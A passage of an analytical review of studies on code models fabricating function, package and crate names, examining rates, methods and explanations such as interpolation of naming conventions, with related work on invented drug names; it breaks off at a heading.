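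GPT-3.5 did better at writing tests for JavaScript packages. In 622 cases, a test crashed with an error typical of fabricated functions and De-Hallucinator prompted the model again. About 27% of the new tests were free of such errors, and 17% passed. In one case, the model had called `push_front` to add an item to the front of a queue, but the real method was `pushFront`. The model may have taken the name from C++, which has a queue with a `push_front` method.

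This 27% only approximates the share of fabrications that are close to a real function. It could be too high, because the model can also get rid of the error by writing a simpler test. The corrected queue test, for example, is much shorter than the original and no longer removes any items. The figure could also be too low, because the search may miss a close match or the model may ignore it.

"Close" can also refer to either spelling or meaning. `push_front` and `pushFront` differ only by an underscore and a capital letter, while `score` and `relevance` have only their meaning in common. It matters to the developer whether a real function does the same job. If one does, the model has only got its name wrong. A fabrication that matches nothing in the library is a better candidate for a function that somebody wishes existed.

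### What checking tools can catch

The newest study of fabrication rates across many libraries is by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, from April 2026. Its headline range of 8.1–40% of responses looks too high given its detailed results. Depending on the benchmark, 5.4–22.2% of the three small models' responses contained an "imaginary feature" (the paper's term). The rate for Qwen3 8B, the newest of the three, was 6.0–7.6%.

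On the benchmark BigCodeBench, 20.4% of GPT-4's programs failed to run, and imaginary features caused 36.6% of those failures, so about 7.5% of all its responses failed for this reason. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, the rate was only about 2%. The 8.1% at the bottom of the headline range is the share of GPT-4's failures on DS-1000 that imaginary features caused, so the range probably describes failed programs instead of all responses.

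Even these lower rates overstate how much the models invent. The paper illustrates imaginary features with four examples, and all four are real names in the wrong place:

- `tf.Session` belonged to the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.
- `sklearn.externals` used to contain the tool that the model tried to import from it.
- `numpy_indexed` is a real package that the test environment evidently lacked.
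- `suffixes` is a parameter of `merge` in pandas, a library for tables of data, but the model passed it to `DataFrame`.

Four illustrations aren't a representative sample. But they suggest that many "imaginary" features are more like `setStreamType` than `getReact`.

Static analysis tools, which check code without running it, could warn developers about such names. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common Python tools, Mypy and Pyright, along with their own grammar of library functions. The tools caught 14% to 85% of made-up features, depending on the model and benchmark.

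The researchers then inspected 200 failures from each of their three benchmarks by hand. Mypy or Pyright had flagged 57% of the failures from DS-1000, but only 38% for the right reason. On the other two benchmarks, the tools flagged 19% and 23%, but only 4% and 10% for the right reason. The researchers estimated that an ideal tool of this kind could catch 77% on DS-1000 and 49–71% on the others. Many of the rest came from unclear tasks or faulty tests, which no checker could fix.

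The main obstacle is that a checker often has to identify the type of object a variable holds before it can determine whether a method exists. To reject `setStreamType`, for instance, it must identify the object as a builder. This is easier in Java, where programmers usually declare types, than in Python, where they often don't.

### Plausible, convenient or requested?

None of these studies checked whether anyone had asked for the functions that models made up. They mainly measure whether a name exists, so a nonsensical name would count as a fabrication just as a plausible one would. The evidence that fabricated functions are plausible comes mostly from individual examples such as `getReact` and `setCubic`. These papers don't report how many fabricated names consist entirely of parts of real names from the same library, though that would be fairly easy to check.

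The benchmarks are even less suited to measuring convenience, because most of them start from a function that exists, hide its name and check what the model writes. The developer already has a function that does the job in one call, so a fabricated one couldn't save any work. Such a benchmark would have marked `tx.create` as a failed attempt at `tx.update`.

The Android updates are an exception, because the correct code often needs several calls and a made-up method could replace some of them. Miranda-Pena and colleagues also used tasks that specify a result and leave the choice of functions to the model. In both cases, researchers could compare the fabricated call with the shortest working code and count the lines it would have saved. But finding functions that developers lack would require a benchmark with tasks that no function in the library can do.

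## The 2024 package study: what 205,474 fabricated names looked like

A fabricated package is easier to recognize than a fabricated function, because a researcher can compare every name with a full list from the registry. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues checked package names this way in 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 language models. The code mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) named a package that didn't exist. They included 205,474 distinct fabricated names.

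The paper won an award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but it tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so its rates are out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reports rates of 3.6–5.0% for five newer models. The older study is still useful for studying why models fabricate names, because the researchers examined the names as well as counting them.

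### How the researchers collected the names

Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had the model Llama 2 turn the official descriptions of thousands of popular packages into coding requests, so a popular package that did the job already existed. When a model fabricated a name in response to one of these requests, developers didn't lack such a package, though they may have found the fabricated name easier to guess than the real one.

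Because import statements don't reliably show which packages a program needs, the researchers collected names in three ways:

1. They searched the models' answers for `pip install` and `npm install` commands.
2. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages it required.
3. They gave the model the original prompt again and asked which packages would be useful for it.

The paper's detailed results show that only about 3% of the names came from install commands. Nearly all the rest were answers to direct questions about packages. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter account of the study, explains that a user might ask such a question after the code fails with a "not found" error. Around 13% of the names in install commands were fabricated, compared with almost 20% overall, although some models wrote far more install commands than others.

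The direct questions also made it hard for the model to avoid naming a package. In the second method, it could answer "None" only if there was no code. In the third, its answer had to begin with a package name. But many programs need only what comes with the language, and some Stack Overflow questions don't call for code at all. That may be why Stack Overflow questions led to a higher fabrication rate than the package-based requests in 29 of the study's 30 tests (16 models in Python, 14 of them also in JavaScript).

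The rates differed widely between models:

| Model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.1% | 35.7% |

On average, 5.2% of the package names from commercial models were fabricated, compared with 21.7% for open models. All three commercial models were versions of GPT and were probably much larger than the open models, so the gap may have more to do with size than with whether a model is commercial or open.

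Counting standard-library modules as fabricated is one mistake that could have inflated these figures. These modules come with the language, so nobody installs them from a registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that earlier studies counted modules such as `os` and `math` as fabricated. In their tests of eight small models, this mistake would have raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. But it may not have affected the 2024 study much. Churilov originally checked names against that study's lists and found no standard-library modules among the names he had counted as fabricated.

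The other is import names such as `yaml`, which the study would count as fabricated packages. That is reasonable for a security study, since `pip install yaml` would install whatever someone had registered under that name, but it is misleading as evidence that a model invented the name.

### Repeating the same prompt

Many of the fabricated names came back when the same prompt was repeated, which suggests they weren't random slips. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to a fabrication and ran each another ten times. Of the fabricated names, 43% came back all ten times, 39% never did, and the other 18% came back in only some of the runs.

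A name that comes back in all ten attempts must be close to the model's standard answer, because even a name with a 90% chance of appearing on each attempt would appear in all ten only about 35% of the time. The names that never came back are harder to interpret, because a name with a 10% chance would also be missing from all ten about 35% of the time. Some could be random slips, and others could be among many names that the model was about equally likely to produce.

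The researchers' temperature settings may have contributed to this split. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, and higher values make it choose less likely ones more often. In the main experiment, the models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but answered the questions about packages at 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to chance. If the repeats used the same settings, a name that came from the original prompt would nearly always return, but one that came from the model's own code might not, because the code was different each time.

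The low temperature also affects another result. Spracklen and colleagues tried to reduce fabrications by discarding unlikely tokens, for example by letting the model choose only from the five most likely. Instead, the rate rose by 1.16% on average. They conclude that models would fabricate packages even if they always chose the most likely token. But if the package questions still ran at a temperature of 0.01, the models were already choosing the most likely token almost every time, and there were hardly any unlikely tokens left to discard.

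Djire and colleagues made a clearer comparison by running their eight models both at a temperature of 1 and with the most likely token chosen every time. Always choosing the most likely token lowered the average fabrication rate only from 29.7% to 25.6%, but the effect varied widely by model. In Python, the rate dropped from 35% to 15% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and rose from 36% to 44% for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B.

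Random sampling can add fabrications. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, GPT-3.5 fabricated 31.8% of its packages and GPT-4 fabricated 8.9%. Some open models allow temperatures up to 5, and as the temperature rose, they came to name more fabricated packages than real ones. But for the small models in the newer study, most fabrications didn't depend on chance.

This counts against random error as the main cause, but it doesn't favour any of the other explanations. Interpolation, training text and the user's own words could each produce the same name when a prompt is repeated. The researchers could have tested the influence of the user's words by rewording the prompts, but they repeated each prompt unchanged.

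### Deleted packages and names from other languages

In ReversingLabs' podcast *The Threat of Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen recalls worrying that most of the names would turn out to be packages that had once existed. That would have meant the models were mostly out of date and had invented little. To check, the researchers used download records to list 12,871 packages that were available on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared. Only 133 of the 76,489 fabricated Python names, or 0.17%, matched a package on that list.

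So deleted packages explain almost none of the fabricated names. Cipollone and colleagues found that outdated names matter more for function parameters. However, the 0.17% figure doesn't rule out the training text as a source, because a name that was never on PyPI would have no download records there. Ravichander and colleagues often found fabricated package names in training text, though some may have been import names.

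Of the fabricated Python names, 6,705 (8.7%) were also real JavaScript packages on npm. Eight other registries, including those for R, Rust and Ruby, together accounted for less than 1%. Like `setStreamType` in the Android example, these names exist elsewhere.

Some of these matches are probably coincidences. npm had 5.1 million packages at the time, about nine times as many as PyPI, and many of the short, obvious names were taken. A model that made up a sensible name for a Python package could easily hit on one already registered on npm without confusing the two languages. The study has no control for this, such as the share of real Python packages named by the models that also have a namesake on npm. If that share were close to 8.7%, there would be little reason to think that the models had confused the two languages. Until someone checks this, 8.7% is best read as an upper limit on the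 share of made-up names that came from such confusion.

### Most names came from a single model

For 81% of the fabricated names, only one model produced that name. Spracklen and colleagues found this surprising because several of the models were closely related and had presumably learned from much the same text. Real packages were much more likely to appear in many models' answers.

This is mild evidence against copying. If a fabricated name were common in public text, several models should have picked it up. The finding is consistent with interpolation, even though the models presumably learned the same naming conventions, because conventions usually allow many names for one thing. A package that extracts tables from PDF files could be `pdf-table-extractor`, `pdf-table-reader`, `pdftables` or `py-pdf-tables`. If a name has three parts and each part has five reasonable options, there are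 125 possible names, so two models could follow the same conventions and still rarely agree.

The 81% also counts a name that appeared once the same as one that appeared hundreds of times. The Python tests produced 192,643 fabricated mentions, or about 2.5 per name. If the 81% refers to those names, the names that only one model produced could account for between about a third and 85% of the mentions. The fabrications that users encounter most often may well be those that more than one model produced.

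Two other results suggest that models fabricate more where they have less training data. In Python, all 16 models had higher fabrication rates for topics that had become popular in the past year, by about 10% on average. Models that named more different packages also fabricated more, while the GPT models mostly kept to well-known ones. This second result may be partly circular, because every new fabricated name adds to the number of different packages. But both results fit what Jain and colleagues found for rare functions. Spracklen gives the same explanation in the ReversingLabs podcast, saying that models almost always get pandas and NumPy right when asked about data science but run into trouble with obscure requests. He adds that the study's wide range of topics may have slightly inflated its rates.

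### Models could often recognize fabricated names

The researchers also gave four models a mixture of real and fabricated names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B were right about names from their own answers more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama 7B did worse because it called most names valid.

Spracklen says the project's most surprising finding was probably that a model would recommend a package and then, when asked directly, say that it didn't exist. The models seem to have a general sense of which names are real. The paper suggests that they can detect their own particular error patterns, but GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better with other models' names (0.91, where 1 is perfect) than with its own (0.89), and the gap was also small for the other three models.

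That sense could just be familiarity. Most of the real names in the test were probably popular packages, which appear thousands of times in a model's training data, so a model would have scored well by calling every unfamiliar name fake. A harder test would pair each fabricated name with a real package that hardly anyone uses.

Still, the models often produced names despite having evidence against them. The first of at least three possible reasons is that the instructions required a package name whether or not the model knew a suitable one.

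The second is that a model writes a name piece by piece. After `react-code`, for example, `mod` completes the name of a real package but `shift` doesn't, and some beginnings have no real completion. A writer of ordinary prose can recover from an odd word by continuing the sentence differently, but a package name has to match exactly. Spracklen describes models reaching these dead ends and links them to unlikely tokens, but a model that always picks the most likely token can reach them too, because the most likely beginning doesn't always belong to a real name. When someone asks about the finished name, the model can evaluate it as a whole.

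The third is that models are rewarded for seeming helpful, which could lead them to name even packages they would recognize as fake. The test results are consistent with this but can't distinguish it from the other two. Recognizing fakes didn't help much either, as letting DeepSeek check and revise its own answers cut its fabrication rate by only about a fifth.

### What edit distance can and cannot show

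To find out how closely the fabricated names resembled real ones, Spracklen and colleagues measured edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another. `crypto` is one edit from `crypt`, for example. For each of the 76,489 Python names, they calculated the distance to the nearest real package:

| Edits to the nearest real package | Share of fabricated Python names |
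|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.4% |
| 3–5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

The last group includes the 20.2% of names that were ten or more edits away. The JavaScript names, which make up more than 60% of the 205,474, were not part of this analysis.

The result shows that most fabricated names aren't misspellings, so a security tool that looks for near-copies of popular packages would miss most of them. The paper also claims that names ten or more edits apart "likely do not share any common theme". Edit distance can't support that conclusion, because it compares characters rather than words.

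Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido, concludes that a model invented the npm package name `react-codeshift` by combining the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Yarn's *jscodeshift* page describes a toolkit for running codemods, which are programs that rewrite other code. npm's *react-codemod* page offers codemods for React, a library for building user interfaces. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the fabricated name to a set of model-written instructions for coding agents from October 2025, and says he registered it himself before an attacker could.

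`react-codeshift` and `react-codemod` both begin with `react-code`, but turning `shift` into `mod` takes five edits. Getting from `react-codeshift` to `jscodeshift` takes six, because `react-` has to become `js`. So the name could hardly be a clearer case of interpolation, and yet it is well outside the range of a typo. (It is a poor example of a package developers wish existed, since `react-codemod` already does what the name promises.)

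Other pairs go wrong in both directions:

| Name | Compared with | Edits | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `save_audio` | `save_video` | 3 | The verb and the pattern |
| `react-codeshift` | `react-codemod` | 5 | `react-code` |
| `react-codeshift` | `jscodeshift` | 6 | `codeshift` |
| `nmap-python` | `python-nmap` | 10 | Every word |
| `mllearnlib` | `learnlib` | 2 | `learnlib` |
| `mllearnlib` | `mllearn` | 3 | `mllearn` |

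The model produces `save_audio`, from the imaginary `media` library, only by interpolation. *ConfuGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting packages with deceptive names, gives the pair with `nmap` as an example of reordered words. The two names consist of exactly the same words, but by edit distance they belong with the most unrelated names in the study.

An attacker made up the name `mllearnlib`. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a package that people could confuse with both `learnlib` and `mllearn`. It combines parts of both names, but it would count as a near-misspelling because it is only two edits from `learnlib`.

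Attackers who want one package name to be mistaken for another also make larger changes. The technology investor IQT studied past attacks on PyPI and found that the 24 names designed to confuse, rather than to catch misspellings, were between 1 and 13 edits from their targets. According to LWN, 17 of them were at least three edits away.

A small edit distance is less informative when a registry holds more names. With 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, Churilov found that 81 of 104 fabricated names were within two edits of a registered package, but concluded that this was not very informative. PyPI was smaller in 2024, but a short made-up name could still be close to a real one by chance. The 2024 study also did not adjust for name length, although six edits replace most of a seven-letter name and leave most of a thirty-letter name intact.

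### The claim that 38% are blends

The study sorted the fabricated names into three groups by how many edits separated them from the nearest real package. Articles about slopsquatting often present these groups as three types of invention. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, also published by Aikido, writes that 38% of the names are "conflations like express-mongoose", 13% are variants of typos and 51% are pure fabrications. In the study, the 38% are names three to five edits from a real package, and nobody checked whether they combined two real names.

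The example, `express-mongoose`, doesn't fit the group. It is eight edits from `mongoose` and nine from `express`, so if those were the nearest real names, it would be among the 48.6% classed as pure fabrications in Durnas's version. It is also a JavaScript name, and the analysis only covered Python. The three percentages add up to 102. The 51% may be a mix-up, because it is the sum of the study's first two groups.

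The Decoder's summary, which gives 38% as the share of names that "resembled real packages", is closer to the paper. But it treats the remaining half as pure invention, which would wrongly include a name like `nmap-python`. The true share of blends could be much lower or much higher than 38%.

### What the names leave open

Spracklen and colleagues say the precise causes of fabricated packages are an open question. They suggest looking at the models' architecture, their training data and how their software splits names into tokens. When the podcast's host asked whether the fabricated names had anything in common, Spracklen said there was no clear pattern, and that he had expected a smaller set of names that kept recurring. But the checks in the paper compared whole names, so they could have missed a pattern in parts of the names.

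A better test of interpolation would split each fabricated name into its parts and check whether all of them occur in real package names. `react-codeshift` would pass, because `react` and `codeshift` both do. Common words will turn up somewhere in a large registry anyway, so the researchers would need real names for comparison. They could remove a few thousand real packages from the registry list and see how many of those names pass when checked against the rest. If fabricated names passed more often than real ones, that would be strong evidence for interpolation. If the rates were the same, models would be following naming conventions about as closely as people do. If most real names passed but most fabricated ones failed, most of the fabricated names must have come from somewhere else. The researchers haven't published the full list of fabricated names, because attackers could use it, but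 they share it with colleagues whose identity they have verified.

Researchers could test the role of helpfulness by asking the same questions again with instructions that explicitly allow the model to answer that no package is needed, or that it doesn't know one. If most fabrications disappeared, the 19.7% rate would largely reflect the demand for a name. If they persisted, the reason the models don't abstain would have to be something in the models themselves.

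The study also can't show whether developers would have wanted any of these packages. For the requests based on package descriptions, a suitable package was already on the registry. But some of the people who asked the Stack Overflow questions may have needed a tool that nobody had written. To find those cases, someone would have to check, for each fabricated name, whether a real package could have done the job.

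## Five models of 2026 and a study of Rust: names that follow conventions

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same 39,969 Python and JavaScript prompts to five newer models and collected one response per prompt from each, 199,840 in total (five are missing). The November 2026 version of the paper replaces the figures in all earlier versions.

Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, looked each one up on the live registries using two methods, and repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counts as fabricated if no such package existed when the model wrote it, even if somebody registered it later, as happened with about 1% of fabricated names within six months.

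| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Responses with a fabricated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of package mentions. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 3.6% is level with that of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, but the two studies collected names differently. The 2024 study got nearly all its names by asking models which packages they needed, while Churilov took names from the responses themselves. Churilov treats the rates as comparable, but the difference in method could hide an improvement or a decline. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training,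 which would lower their rates.

All four developers have released newer models since. Churilov also didn't test agents that can search a registry or read documentation, so the rates apply to models writing from memory in spring 2026.

### What changed since 2024

DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model of the five, and its rate is in the middle of the commercial ones. In 2024, open models averaged 21.7%. But only the strongest open models have closed the gap with commercial ones. The eight small open models that Djire and colleagues tested, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fabricated between 16% and 48% of their packages across four programming languages. These models had to answer with only a list of packages, so they had little room to abstain. Within each of three model families, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller one's, which suggests that size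 matters more than whether a model is open.

Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, so size doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Churilov has no explanation for this result. The two models also shared few fabricated names, so Sonnet wasn't simply making Haiku's mistakes plus some of its own.

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of fabricated packages per mention and the lowest per response. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain a fabricated package. Churilov ran this model with minimal reasoning to save money, so its blank answers may be weak evidence of whether it recognized gaps in its knowledge.

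Python now has a higher rate than JavaScript for all five models, the reverse of 2024. Churilov suggests this is because npm names follow a fairly uniform style, while Python package names vary in their use of single words, underscores, dots and dashes, and often differ from the name used in code. That gives a model more ways to combine the right parts into the wrong name. This is a reasonable guess, but the study doesn't test it.

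In 2024, Stack Overflow questions nearly always led to more fabrications than requests written from package descriptions. The reverse was also true of Churilov's models, which fabricated 4.8% and 5.4% of mentions in the two sets of description-based requests, compared with 2.3% and 3.1% for Stack Overflow. Churilov suspects that artificial prompts look less like the models' training data. The way the researchers collected names may also have contributed, because in 2024 they asked models directly for packages even when the task needed none.

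The higher rates for description-based requests are relevant to the idea that models fabricate what developers wish existed, because a suitable package already existed for every one of those requests.

### Correct imports and wrong packages

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper overstated the rates because they treated import names, such as `yaml` for PyYAML, as package names. The new version uses a public list that matches about 1,157 import names to their packages. It no longer counts a Python name as fabricated if the list links it to a real package and the name appears only in import statements. Names that a model also wrote in an install command still count.

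For Claude Haiku 4.5, this and other corrections reduced fabricated mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings no registry would accept. The fabrication rates of all five models fell by about a fifth, and import names were the largest correction for each. Rare import names that aren't on the list still count as fabrications.

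Checking names against a registry can also make a model seem too reliable, because a name can exist and still be wrong. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked four Python names that Raj and Sahu had given as examples of hallucinations and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`. Another was `haystack`, a tool for searching a program's memory. The intended package was `haystack-ai`, a framework for building applications on language models.

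Half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged were registered packages like these. Churilov's method would count them as real, so the true share of wrong package names is probably higher than 3.6–5.0%. Using one of these packages by mistake is like calling a real function that does the wrong job. The wrong name can also be a convenient guess. A developer would try `tabula` first, but the package they want has a slightly longer name.

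### The 104 names that all five models made up

The five models fabricated 2,282 distinct names, 104 of which came from all five. Those 104 make up less than 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 fabricated mentions, or 42%. In the 2024 study, 81% of the fabricated names came from a single model, which made most fabrications look specific to one model. Churilov's figures suggest that the names users encounter are much more predictable, because a few shared names recur so often.

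Of the 104 names, 88 are for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Fifty-four are one edit away from a registered package, and these account for 58% of the mentions. A single edit could make a singular word plural or drop a final digit. Churilov withholds the names because an attacker could register them, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of edit are common.

Some of the 54 could also be close to a real name by chance. Churilov rejected a limit of two edits for this reason but doesn't estimate how many names would fall within one edit by chance. If the neighbouring package usually does the task in the prompt, the model probably got that package's name slightly wrong.

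Churilov suggests two causes for the shared names. The first is training text in which people use a package's informal name, or the name of one of its modules, instead of its registry name. Companies collect much the same public text, so their models could all pick up the same wrong name. The second is that models extend naming conventions too far. The study doesn't test either cause. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had 344 fabricated names in common out of 1,005, far more than any other pair, and Churilov can't determine whether this comes from shared training text or similar naming habits.

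Searching text from before 2026 for the 104 names, and especially for install commands that contain them, would help to separate the two.

Churilov illustrates an overextended convention with Ember, a JavaScript framework for web applications. On npm, a name such as `@ember/service` normally refers to the package `service` from the organization `ember`. Ember programs import `@ember/service`, but it comes inside Ember's main package, `ember-source`, and nobody can install it separately. Four such names are among the 104. According to Churilov, models have learned the convention and wrongly apply it to installation.

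That may be partly a counting error. Schipper reports that the security company Socket found that all four names are valid Ember imports. Churilov collected JavaScript names from import statements as well as install commands, but the correction for import names covers only Python. Some or all of the 148 mentions of these names, out of 209 mentions of JavaScript names on the shared list, may therefore be correct code.

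Two other examples from Churilov are clearer, although the paper doesn't say whether they are among the 104. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was writing code for OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for monitoring software. It imported a real package, `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, and a fabricated one, `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`. Both names consist of the word "exporter", a type of data and a destination (Jaeger is a program for viewing traces). The fabricated name is the same kind of guess as `save_audio`, the function missing from the imaginary `media` library.

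In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a tool called `sql2dbml` and linked to the package `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`. The model seems to have spelled out the tool's name and placed it under the matching organization. Churilov printed these examples because both organizations already own their npm scopes, so no outsider can register the names. This choice also makes the examples unrepresentative, since scoped names follow unusually clear conventions.

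If either of Churilov's causes is right, many of the shared names refer to software that already exists. Developers might wish the guessed name worked, as with `imread`, but they wouldn't lack the software itself.

### Rust, where most names seem close to real ones

In the programming language Rust, a package is called a crate. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, report that fabricated crate names are mostly small variations on real ones. They gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks were to answer 1,001 popular Stack Overflow questions, write 793 functions from GitHub projects based on descriptions, and respond to 1,000 requests that another model had written from crate descriptions.

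The researchers checked 48,494 crate mentions against a list of real crates and found that 22.2% weren't on it. The rate ranged from 16.2% for Gemini to 26.9% for Claude. They then set aside the names of modules, which are sections within a crate, and measured how far the remaining 5,647 distinct names were from the nearest real crate. The average distance was 3.42 edits. In a third of cases, the name lacked a hyphen that the nearest real crate had.

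The way the study recognized crates weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that models write names by convention and get small details wrong. Rust code separates the parts of a path with two colons, and one of the study's rules treats whatever comes before them as a crate. The rule correctly identifies `tokio` as a crate in `tokio::spawn`, but it also treats `HashMap` as a crate in `HashMap::new()`. `HashMap` is a type from Rust's standard library, and the code is correct as long as the program has imported it from there.

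Zheng and colleagues interpret such cases as models confusing modules with crates, and suggest that the models are applying Python's import conventions to Rust. They don't describe checking whether the program had imported the name. Their ten most frequent "crates" all match types or modules that come with Rust, and five have a stray "t" in front, probably left over from a tab character. They acknowledge that their method may mistake other identifiers for crates.

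The missing hyphens may have the same origin. Suppose a crate called `media-clip` defines a type called `MediaClip`. A program that correctly writes `MediaClip::new()` would seem to use a crate called `mediaclip`. All four of the paper's examples of missing hyphens match the names of types in widely used Rust libraries, and Rust doesn't allow hyphens in type names.

Other results also suggest that the 22.2% mainly measures something other than knowledge of crates. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model (0.5 billion parameters) had a rate of 20.4%, and the largest (32 billion) had 20.1%. The largest model's rate stayed between 20.7% and 21.1% when the temperature was raised from 0 to 5, which should make the output extremely random. Adding the names and descriptions of relevant real crates to the prompt changed the rates of three open models by no more than two percentage points.

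Zheng and colleagues attribute the small effect of size to a lack of Rust code in the training data. But when Djire and colleagues asked models directly for Rust crates, size made a large difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 fabricated 63% of its crates, and the 3-billion-parameter version fabricated 34%. Adding information about real crates to the prompt reduced the average rate by 25 percentage points. If most of the names in Zheng's study were ordinary types, better knowledge of crates would hardly have changed the result, because good Rust code contains types too.

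### Comparing Rust with Python

The names in the Rust study look far closer to real packages than the Python names from 2024:

| Edits to the nearest real package | Python, share of distinct names | Rust, share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.4% | 40.8% |
| 3–5 | 37.9% | 45.7% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | 13.5% |

Zheng and colleagues think Rust's more standardized names may explain the difference. But the Python figures count each name once, while the Rust figures count a name every time it appears, so a few common names can dominate. If the names that models repeat most are also the closest to real packages, counting every appearance will produce shorter distances even where the two sets of names are equally close. Churilov's data shows signs of this, since names one edit from a real package are 52% of the shared names but 58% of their mentions.

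Rust's smaller registry should raise the average edit distance, since an invented name has fewer real names nearby. But short names are never many edits apart, so if the study mistook short type names for crates, that alone could lower the average considerably.

Compiling the programs with their intended crates available would be a better test. The Rust compiler accepts `HashMap::new()` if the program has imported the type, and reports an error if it can't find a crate. Researchers could then measure edit distance only for the missing crates. Until someone does this, the 3.42 edits are weak evidence about how models make up names.

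### Invented drugs with real endings

The effect of naming conventions is hard to isolate in code, because a plausible function name usually also describes something useful. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *What's in a Name?* by using invented drugs. Many drug names have standardized endings. For example, a name ending in "-cillin" indicates a type of antibiotic.

The researchers started with 653 real drugs, such as ampicillin. For each, they made a fake name, such as "dimicillin", by joining a meaningless beginning to the real ending. They also made a nonsense name, such as "dimiglimto", by giving the same beginning a meaningless ending. They checked that none of the fake names appeared as a drug in Google's results. Since the fake and nonsense names begin the same way and have similar lengths, a difference in how models treat them must come from the ending.

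Ten models took two tests. In one, they chose what the drug was from the definition that matched its name's ending, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". In the other, they answered a question about the drug, such as whether it was effective for a particular illness, and another model judged whether the answer treated the drug as real. In both tests, models accepted the fake names more often than the nonsense names. Some models trained for medicine often accepted the nonsense names as well.

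A familiar ending was enough to make models treat "dimicillin" as real more often, though nobody had wished for such a name. The effect appeared even when the researchers attached endings to everyday words, as in "tablecillin". This supports interpolation as an explanation for fabricated names that no developer would want, such as Android's `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`.

Of 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, 31% consisted entirely of claims about real drugs, and another 47% mixed such claims with invented ones. When three models accepted fake or nonsense names, 66–98% of their answers expressed no uncertainty, depending on the model and type of name. Asking models to reason before answering made them more cautious, but they also rejected slightly more real drugs.

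A model's explanation often left out what it had relied on. Mo and colleagues gave three small models fake versions of 70 drugs that the models had seemed to identify mainly by the endings of their names, and asked the models to explain their answers. The models chose the definition that matched the ending 109 times out of 210 but mentioned the ending in only 22 of those answers. Asking a coding model why it used a particular function may therefore be a poor way to find out where the name came from.

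In OLMo-3-7B, the researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that controlled how much the model relied on the ending of a drug's name. Weakening it made the model switch to "non-existent drug" in 84% of cases where it had strongly preferred the matching definition. Strengthening it had the opposite effect in 76% of cases where the model had rejected the drug. Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect.

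The experiment is evidence for why a model might carry on after writing a plausible name instead of noticing that it doesn't exist. It doesn't show how models come up with names, because the researchers supplied them. Drug-name endings are also much more regular than package names. GPT-4 Turbo recognized most fabricated packages when asked about them directly in the 2024 study, so conventions may be less convincing in code, or a direct question may make the model more careful.

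In the work on cloud functions, models were worse at rare functions than at common ones. Similarly, in the drug study's multiple-choice test, OLMo relied somewhat more on the endings of drugs that appeared less often in its training text. Both results fit interpolation, although the drug correlation was weak, at −0.21, and the open questions showed no clear relationship.

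## Asking 17 models for things that do not exist

The drug experiment tested whether models accept made-up names that someone else supplies. Dasu, Kundu and Tan did much the same with code. For *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), they gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, either because the task was impossible or because the request named something that doesn't exist. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) had already described a similar benchmark, made by planting faulty premises in standard coding exercises.

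### How the benchmark works

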